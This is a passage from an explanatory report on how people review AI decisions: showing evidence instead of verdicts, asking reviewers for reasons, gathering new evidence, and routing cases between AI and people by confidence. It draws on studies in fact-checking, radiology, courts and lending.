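That comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the 26.6% excludes selected reviews that the system judged good enough already. Even if reviewers revised none of the selected reviews that received no comments, they revised 22.4% of all those selected, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. The prompt clearly caused many people to revise, but most still ignored it. The researchers estimated, using AI, that reviewers acted on about 18% of the comments.

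The evidence that the revisions improved the reviews is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from those whose writers had received three or four comments and followed more than 60% of them, so the result doesn't measure the average effect of sending comments. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators of peer reviews tend to favour long ones.

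The comments mainly concerned how reviewers expressed their criticisms. The system seldom challenged a misunderstanding, because it could do so only when the error was certain and it could quote the passage that showed it. The comments had little direct influence on reviewers' opinions of the papers. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received comments changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the change in average scores did not differ between the groups.

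Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected for feedback, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a higher acceptance rate wouldn't have shown better judgment, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. The gain-per-prompt formula can't be applied here for the same reason, since it requires a count of right and wrong first decisions.

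## Asking for evidence and reasons

Reviewers who take a second look at a case often still lack the facts they need to correct a mistake. An evidence request tries to fix this, and can take three forms:

- **Showing evidence.** The AI presents the material it found, such as quotations from web pages, and withholds its verdict.
- **Asking for reasons.** The reviewer has to cite evidence for the decision or write a justification.
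- **Obtaining new evidence.** Someone gets a fact that wasn't in the file, for example by asking a loan applicant for a payslip.

Showing evidence has the best experimental support, although the benefit disappeared in a later test with more practised reviewers. Asking for reasons can backfire if only the reviewers who disagree with the AI have to give them. New evidence can reveal things that neither the AI nor the reviewer knew, but when one lender had its staff interview applicants, the staff's decisions were slightly less profitable on average than the AI's recommendations.

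### Evidence in place of a verdict

The argument for showing evidence without a verdict makes four claims:

1. A verdict gives reviewers a way to skip the evidence, so withholding it makes them judge the case themselves.
2. The AI finds relevant evidence that reviewers would miss or take longer to find.
3. That evidence is useful even when the AI would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.
4. Reviewers can interpret the evidence correctly.

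In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

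The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while online raters working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's answers for the other sentences and looked for the best way to help people judge these 280.

The study compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group had no AI help, and the other nine each saw a different display. The displays included search results, with or without selected quotations, and various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. One group saw a "debate", in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. All the raters could do their own research online.

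| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations got about half that benefit without the harm. Search results alone made little difference (68.7% overall), so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered. The debate group scored 64.9%, possibly because it had to read twice as much text as any other group.

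The evidence that verdicts cause harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop in accuracy on the AI's errors is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with unaided work. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would show a difference this large about 19% of the time. The overall difference between showing quotations alone and showing them with the reasoning and verdict could also be due to chance.

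Which display is best depends on how often the AI is right. If raters' accuracy rates stayed as they are in the table, quotations alone would produce more correct answers when the AI was right on less than about 74% of cases, and the full display would produce more above that. The AI's accuracy on Jain's 280 sentences was well below this point because the researchers chose the sentences on which it was least confident. An organisation that shows people every case, including those the AI usually gets right, might get higher overall accuracy by displaying the verdict, but its reviewers would then catch fewer of the AI's errors.

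### The combined system and the effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations, to take a majority vote on each sentence. When the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and these raters decided the other 280, accuracy on the full set was 91.3%. The AI alone scored 87.7%, and the same system with unaided raters scored 89.3%.

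Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the two-point advantage over unaided raters may have come partly from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, while many of the people who saw quotations had taken part in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to overstate a system's performance.

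The results of a later round are another reason to suspect that practice contributed to the earlier gain. By then, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the 280 hard sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% the earlier group scored with quotations. Quotations no longer improved raters' scores significantly. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided raters. The combined system now scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations.

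One explanation is that the practised raters had become good at finding evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little, but its verdict could still mislead them. If so, an evidence display would be most useful to new staff or on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and an organisation would need to keep testing whether it still helped.

### An experiment that favoured step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Jain's result. In this experiment, 101 US radiologists were each given 20 written cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

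| AI output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (top choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or no explanation. Those who saw the reasoning did reject many more wrong diagnoses than those who saw the ranked list. Radiologists may not have looked beyond the list because it seemed complete.

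Part of the advantage came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. That extra case could explain at most five points of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups, and only if every radiologist followed the AI on it and would otherwise have got it wrong.

The researchers tried to remove the effect of better advice in two ways, with different results. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases on which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with little or no explanation and 95.8% with the ranked list. The second analysis leaves out the cases where the format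 was most likely to matter, so it doesn't rule out a real benefit.

The experiment also had no group that saw evidence without a diagnosis, so it can't show whether reasoning is better than evidence alone. The radiologists already had the scan and the patient's history, whereas Jain's raters needed someone to find the relevant web pages.

### The cost of checking

Reviewers have less reason to check the AI when checking is slow, because a check is worthwhile only if it takes less time than it is expected to save. Comparing a quotation with its source takes a few seconds and is often worthwhile, but reading a long file may not be.

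Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice. When a task took more effort to work out alone, people who saw explanations used them and relied less on the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its prediction. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and a bonus for correct answers reduced it. Participants also gave up some pay to get help on harder tasks or to get clearer explanations.

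*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. For example, a reviewer can use a quotation to verify what date a contract gives, but not whether a borrower will repay a loan.

The effort needed to check an answer doesn't explain the difference between the fact-checking and radiology results very well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning didn't reject more wrong diagnoses than colleagues who saw little or no explanation. They should have rejected more if the reasoning helped mainly by making checking easier, which it might do by naming findings they can compare with the scan.

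In Jain's experiment, every form of AI help made raters slower, and quotations added more time than most of the other displays. The extra time could mean that quotations gave raters something useful to check, or that raters had no verdict to use as a shortcut. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unlike the bonus in the Vasconcelos experiments, this bonus didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

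The AI's accuracy is a simpler explanation. It was right on about 60% of Jain's hard sentences and 80% of the radiology cases with step-by-step reasoning. If the AI had been right 80% of the time in Jain's study, then by the rates in Jain's table, people would have been slightly more accurate with the full display (77.8%) than with quotations alone (76.2%). Persuasive output raises overall accuracy when it is usually right, even if it doesn't help people notice when it is wrong.

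### A court assistant with citations

Courts offer a clearer example of work where finding a fact takes much longer than confirming it. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, granting the claim uncontested. The Los Angeles Superior Court's attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted these judgments. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

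The team built an assistant that searches case files, which average about 55 pages, and extracts relevant quotations and tables. After confirming that these appear in the file, it makes a recommendation on whether the case meets each requirement, with links to the cited passages. Unlike Jain's quotation display, it shows a recommendation alongside the evidence.

In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The largest gains came on facts that someone would otherwise have to find in many pages of documents:

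| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

This pattern fits the explanation based on the effort of checking. Worledge and colleagues also report that students using the assistant rejected most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some on questions that unaided students had answered correctly.

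The trial doesn't show that the citations caused the improvement, because no group saw recommendations without citations or citations without recommendations. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved a lot just by following it. The website also marked as satisfied any requirement left unfinished after ten minutes, so some of the accuracy gain could have come from students working faster.

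The students got better at catching defective cases less consistently than they improved in overall accuracy. On the last requirement in the table, they caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it, but with it they also rejected slightly more valid requests. For the debtor's address, they caught 12 of 19 with the assistant and 13 without it. These numbers are too small to show much. Citations are also better for confirming that a document is present than that it is missing. A reviewer can check a quoted payment date in seconds, but if the assistant reports that no sworn statement supports the date, the reviewer may have to search the file.

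### Making reviewers accountable for their decisions

Accurate evidence on the screen doesn't help reviewers who don't look at it. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to act. The students knew that the aid could fail but that their gauges were always accurate. On average, those with the aid followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to report, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events.

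Asking reviewers for reasons is supposed to keep them from accepting wrong verdicts from the AI. This assumes that reviewers accept wrong verdicts because they don't look for contrary evidence, that they will look if they expect to justify their decision, and that they will recognise the evidence when they find it. It also assumes that they can't give an acceptable reason without looking, which is doubtful when the AI has already supplied an explanation they can copy.

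The evidence comes mostly from studies of accountability in general. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, for example, students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for particular results, such as their accuracy. This is more direct evidence for telling reviewers that their accuracy matters than for making them write a paragraph for every case.

The result did not fully extend to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a summary of experiments with students and pilots, reports that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful people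 may be more likely to feel accountable. An employer's reporting rule may not make people feel accountable.

Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough on its own. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which telling people they were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but giving them separate ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. Unlike a reminder, more detailed information gives people something to check.

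### Why extra work discourages disagreement

Many organisations ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI, which makes agreement the easier choice. The practice is understandable, since an override is unusual and a later reader may want to know why it happened.

Suppose a reviewer in a yes-or-no case thinks that the AI is wrong with probability $r$. Let $B$ be how much the reviewer values a right decision over a wrong one, and let $k$ be the cost of writing the reason, both in minutes of effort. Overriding the AI is worthwhile for the reviewer only if $rB-k$ is greater than $(1-r)B$, which means

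$$r > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2B}.$$

A reviewer who doesn't have to give a reason should override the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If a right decision is worth ten minutes of effort to the reviewer, and overriding requires a reason that takes four minutes to write, the reviewer has to be more than 70% sure that the AI is wrong before an override is worth the effort. A reviewer who is 65% sure will then accept the AI's verdict.

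Asking reviewers for a reason both when they agree with the AI and when they override it removes this bias if both reasons take the same effort. But agreeing is often easier to justify, because the reviewer can repeat the AI's explanation. A fairer rule would ask for something equally easy to provide for either decision, such as the page that best supports it. The organisation could ask for this in only a random sample of cases, as long as it samples agreements and overrides at the same rate.

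Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar burden on 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Half only had to mark each figure correct or incorrect. The others also had to enter the right value for any figure they marked incorrect. The researchers scored the last seven of ten tables, and four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

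Participants who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't change the results.

So extra work made people less willing to disagree with the AI, without making them less accurate overall. If the AI were wrong much less often than four times in seven, the same change in behaviour would probably raise overall accuracy but let more of the AI's errors through, as in the earlier example of supervisors approving overrides.

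Laziness may not be the whole explanation. Looking for the right value could also have shown some participants that the AI's figure was correct, which would explain part of the fall in false corrections. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each figure is correct and another supply the corrections. This would remove the reason to avoid marking errors, but the first group would no longer test its judgments by trying to correct the figures. The second group could provide that check if its members were allowed to decide that the original figure was right.

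Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Effort was not the main obstacle to catching this last group, and asking for reasons won't help someone who doesn't know the relevant rule. Showing the rule next to the figure may not be enough either, because these participants had the definitions on every screen.

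### What written reasons leave out

A written reason may not show how much the AI influenced the decision. For example, a caseworker might read that the AI recommends refusing a benefit, then find an income figure above the limit and write "income too high". The caseworker would have written the same note if they had found the figure before seeing the recommendation, or if the recommendation had led them to overlook an exemption on the next page.

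The AI's influence is the difference between what the reviewer decided and what they would have decided without the AI. The reviewer's stated reasons describe only the actual decision. Reviewers may not know what they would otherwise have decided, and some have a motive to misreport it. For example, a reviewer who wants to seem independent may not mention the AI, and one who expects criticism may mention it to share the blame.

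The fact-checking experiment shows how an organisation can measure this influence without asking reviewers about it. Jain and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much worse than unaided raters on the same sentences. Any of the misled raters could have justified their answer by citing a claim on the screen, so reading their justifications might not have revealed the AI's influence. An employer could make a similar comparison by hiding the AI's verdict in a random sample of cases, or by recording each reviewer's first judgment before the verdict appears. Written reasons are still useful for other purposes, such as giving a rejected applicant something specific to appeal against.

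### Obtaining new evidence

Sometimes the file doesn't contain the answer, so neither closer reading nor a better explanation will supply it. Obtaining new evidence makes sense only if a missing fact could change the decision, someone can get it with reasonable effort and expense, and the reviewer will interpret it correctly.

Suppose reviewers decide 70 of 100 doubtful applications correctly, and that requesting a document each time would raise this to 85. If each request takes ten minutes of staff time, each of the 15 extra correct decisions takes about 67 minutes. If reviewers can identify 50 applications in which no document could change the decision, and skip those requests, this falls to about 33 minutes. Applicants also have to find the document and wait longer for an answer.

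Field data on reviews of this kind come from LendingClub, a US online lender that used an algorithm to set interest rates and verified some applications afterwards. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) analyses the company's data from 2007 to 2020. It reports that LendingClub chose some borrowers for verification at random, even when it had no need to review them. This let the researchers compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles.

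Verified borrowers ended up with higher interest rates, and the increases predicted who would later default beyond what the algorithm's own rate predicted. The higher rates may themselves have caused defaults by making loans harder to repay. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 as a separate source of variation in rates. They concluded that the reviewers had mainly identified riskier borrowers.

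This suggests that human review added information that the algorithm's rate didn't reflect, though that information may not have come from new evidence. Woo and colleagues think that reviewers interpreted the same borrower information differently from the algorithm and may also have raised rates out of caution. But verification can reveal new facts, such as a payslip that contradicts an applicant's stated income. According to ConsumerAffairs, LendingClub may ask for payslips or tax records to verify income. To separate the effect of new evidence from that of reinterpretation, a lender could randomly assign some applications to review with new documents and others to review of the existing file.

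The comparison also depends on how random the selection was. ConsumerAffairs describes a screening process that uses hundreds of data points to identify applications that need further verification. If LendingClub tended to verify people who looked risky in ways the researchers' matched profiles didn't capture, those borrowers would probably have defaulted more often anyway. The higher default rates could then reflect why those borrowers were chosen rather than anything reviewers learned.

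A Chinese small-business lender goes further and interviews its applicants. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loans that the lender approved in 2024. An AI first analysed more than 20,000 variables and recommended whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, and made the final decision.

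On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although the officers did better on 52% of loans. The study covers only approved loans, so it doesn't count any losses that officers avoided by rejecting applicants the AI would have accepted. The company also had aims other than maximising profit per loan. It had brought officers back because the AI was rejecting too many applicants, and the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans.

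Officers added more value when their notes included information that is hard to quantify, such as support from the borrower's family or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower or a colleague involved in the loan, when the case was complex, and when they were likely to be tired. These correlations don't prove that the extra information improved the decisions, but they suggest that an interview can introduce new biases as well as new facts.

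In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated loan officers. Chen and colleagues found that after this change, the hard-to-quantify information was associated with a larger gain in profit, and personal connections did less harm. Complexity and tiredness did more harm, possibly because officers now had more to consider in each decision.

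## Deciding which cases go to a person

The Chinese lender had a loan officer make the final decision on each application. An organisation can instead let the AI decide most cases and send people only the ones where they are likely to do better than the AI. Routing is the rule for which cases go to the AI and which go to a person.

Routing can save a lot of work, but researchers have found it hard to make decisions more accurate this way. In a large 2026 test, a perfect router would have beaten the AI by almost 13 percentage points. The routers the researchers built did slightly worse, on average, than giving every case to either people or the AI, whichever was better overall. Most of these routers relied on the AI's confidence, which is a poor guide to where people do better. Routing by confidence also misses the errors that the AI makes with high confidence, so an organisation that uses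 it needs to check a random sample of the cases left to the AI.

### Three meanings of "edge case"

A common proposal is that AI should handle routine cases and people should handle edge cases. But "edge case" can mean three different things:

- **The AI is unsure.** It reports low confidence, or gives different answers when asked the same question several times.
- **The case is unlike past cases.** For example, a scan comes from a new type of machine. The AI may still report high confidence, because it can be wrong about unfamiliar cases without any sign of doubt.
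- **The rule is unclear.** People who know all the facts still disagree about the right decision, because the rule doesn't settle it.

To find unfamiliar cases, a system needs to compare them with something other than the AI's confidence. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a related method for checking data that software has collected from scientific papers. The method gives each value separate scores for how far it departs from physical constraints, from the consensus of other values and from a model's predictions. It divides each score by that score's flagging threshold and keeps the largest result. Values with a result above 1 are treated as suspicious, and people review the most suspicious ones first.

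Cases with unclear rules need a different response, because another reviewer can only add another opinion. Someone has to decide what the rule means before anyone can say which answers are wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements that reveal an error from those in which both sides have defensible reasons. It cites an audit in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations but showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. In the VERDICT exercise described earlier, the clinician could flag such cases by choosing "ambiguous".

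### Routing by a confidence threshold

Most routing systems look for cases of the first kind, where the AI is unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built one for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten photographs show no animal. The system works in four steps:

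1. An AI scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. A score near either end means that the AI is confident, and a score in between means that it is unsure.
2. The designers take past photographs with known answers, for which they have both the AI's scores and people's answers.
3. They try many pairs of cut-offs. For each pair, they calculate how accurate the combined system would have been if people had decided the photographs that scored between the cut-offs and the AI had decided the rest.
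4. They keep the most accurate pair that doesn't send people more photographs than they have time for.

If $m(x)$ is the AI's score for photograph $x$, the system sends the photograph to a person when

$$\theta_1 \le m(x) \le \theta_2.$$

The designers choose the cut-offs $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to maximise accuracy while keeping the share of photographs sent to people below a limit $r$.

Bondi's team chose cut-offs for the AI's score that sent about 1% of photographs to people. The AI was right on 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the rest, so its score was a good indicator of where it would fail. The team estimated that people would need at most three hours a month to review the selected photographs, compared with 302 hours to review every photograph.

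A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for whether a person would do better. Researchers have tried to correct this by also predicting the person's accuracy on each case, an approach called learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should also depend on how much harm an error would do and what the review costs. A case that is probably wrong may still be a poor use of a reviewer's time if the reviewer can't fix it.

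A system can also send only parts of a case to a person. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had an AI rate scientific papers on ten aspects. Their method then chose a few aspects for people to rate, favouring those that mattered most to the final score and on which the AI's ratings left the most uncertainty. On about 3,400 conference papers, it predicted final review scores about as well as a full set of human ratings would have, using 20–30% of the human input. The test doesn't show whether the reviewers' scores were right.

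### Calibration and discrimination

An AI's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases go to a person. Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so the AI is right on about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence. Routing requires confidence that discriminates, meaning it is higher on the AI's right answers than on its wrong ones.

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and states 90% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 100 answers are wrong. Another AI, also right on 900, states 60% confidence on all its right answers and 50% on all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but sending every case below 55% to a person would catch all 100 errors without sending any right answers.

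The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Developers can improve calibration by rescaling the AI's stated confidence, for example by turning every 90% into 75%. If the rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, it can't improve discrimination, and a single threshold adjusted to the new scale will select exactly the same cases as before. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, one rescaling cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 18.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The researchers used a similar rescaling for routing, and their best router was only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone.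 On deception-detection tasks, every confidence measure they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Calibration matters when a system compares the AI's confidence with a person's, because the two need to be on the same scale. The person has to judge the case before the system can make that comparison, so the system may improve accuracy but doesn't save the reviewer any work.

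### The most that routing can gain

Even a perfect router can only choose between the answers that the person and the AI would give. Its potential therefore depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Let $B$ be the share of cases that both get right, $\Omega$ the share that only the person gets right, and $R$ the share that only the AI gets right. The person's accuracy is $B+\Omega$ and the AI's is $B+R$. A router that always picked a right answer when there was one would score $B+\Omega+R$. Its gain over the better of the two is

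$$(B+\Omega+R)-\max(B+\Omega,\;B+R)=\min(\Omega,R).$$

Routing cases between the person and the AI can raise accuracy above that of the better one alone by at most the smaller of two shares: the cases only the person gets right and the cases only the AI gets right. If both are 80% accurate but fail on the same cases, routing can't improve accuracy.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these shares in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions. The two "both" figures in this table can be calculated from the others they report.

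| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI scored 65.3% and people scored 62.5%. An ideal router would have scored 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 points over the AI.

The potential gain from sending cases to people shrinks as the AI improves, because people can't correct more errors than the AI makes. If an AI is right 95% of the time, even ideal routing can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points. Shi's team chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct. Many workplaces that use AI will have less to gain.

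### What real routers achieved

Shi and colleagues tested 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether statements about a culture were true. They recruited 416 online raters, who made 35,613 judgments. Three raters answered each question under each set of conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

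The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling, AI model and type of help for the raters. For each, they reported the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which makes routing look better than it would in practice. Even so, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the human answer. Some routers helped a little. Across all the test questions, the best router combining Sonnet with unaided raters scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for an ideal router.

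The AI's confidence only moderately separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People also weren't always better when the AI was unsure. On questions where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right more often on cultural knowledge when the two differed (33 questions to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). Sending all such questions to people would therefore help on cultural knowledge but do harm on reasoning puzzles.

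The researchers also asked a language model to read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. They gave it rules based on earlier findings about what people and AI do well. On average, this method scored about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

Routing had even less room to help in the earlier study by Xu and an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people 49.9%, and people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best router gained 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 test questions, which is far too few to rule out chance.

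Routing is meant to help on cases like this study's 122 low-confidence questions, which came from the bottom 10% of confidence in most datasets. These questions were hard for both the AI, which got 37.7% of them right, and individual people, who got only 28.4%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they scored 38.3%, about the same as the AI.

Routing worked better in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. An organisation can check whether this is true of its own reviewers by having them judge a few hundred low-confidence cases without the AI's answer. If they do no better than the AI, sending them those cases won't improve accuracy.

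### Help from the AI can reduce the potential gain

Routing works only if reviewers catch the AI's errors, and showing them the AI's output can make them worse at it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer caught 60 of the AI's 100 errors unaided and 30 after seeing the AI's verdicts. An ideal router could therefore reach 96% accuracy with the unaided reviewer but only 93% with the aided one.

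Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with two forms of AI help. In one, raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers where its confidence was high.

| | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, unaided | Same, with help | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
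| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But by the same calculation as before, the three answers cut the share of questions that only people got right from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which would have lowered an ideal router's score from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

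Raters seldom spotted a better alternative when offered several answers, though the list was meant to help them do so. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one.

These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the whole drop, because the researchers collected the aided and unaided judgments in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. The AI that helped the raters also couldn't search the web, whereas the benchmark version could on two of the datasets. One of these was a set of factual questions, on which people who saw the three answers were 26 points less accurate. Some of the raters' errors may therefore have come from the assistant giving worse answers than the benchmark version. Still, an organisation that routes cases to people for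 an independent judgment has good reason to withhold the AI's answer.

### Larger gains in clinical studies

Earlier medical research had more encouraging results. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoDoC, a system that learns when to accept an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to clinicians. Compared with British breast screening, which has two readers for each scan, like the German programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. The researchers also found that in some circumstances no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence could have helped significantly.

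The breast-screening gain looks much larger than those in the 2026 studies partly because it is a percentage of errors rather than of all cases. If 4% of women received a false positive, a 25% cut would lower this to 3%, an improvement of one percentage point. That is still worthwhile when a programme screens millions of women, and the saving in labour may matter more. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a later system for assessing liver scarring, which also combined AI with radiologists, cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

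CoDoC's results were calculated from past records, not measured in a clinic that used it. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the settings as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions after the system had removed the easy cases. They might not, because cancer would be more common among the scans they still saw. The study of old mammograms added to a hospital's workload suggests that radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common, and they may also raise more false alarms.

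### Errors that come with high confidence

A confidence threshold sends a person only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, so it misses the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. These may be the most dangerous errors, since nobody has a reason to look for them. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out about AI systems that grade clinical text, a system can't refer a failure that it doesn't detect.

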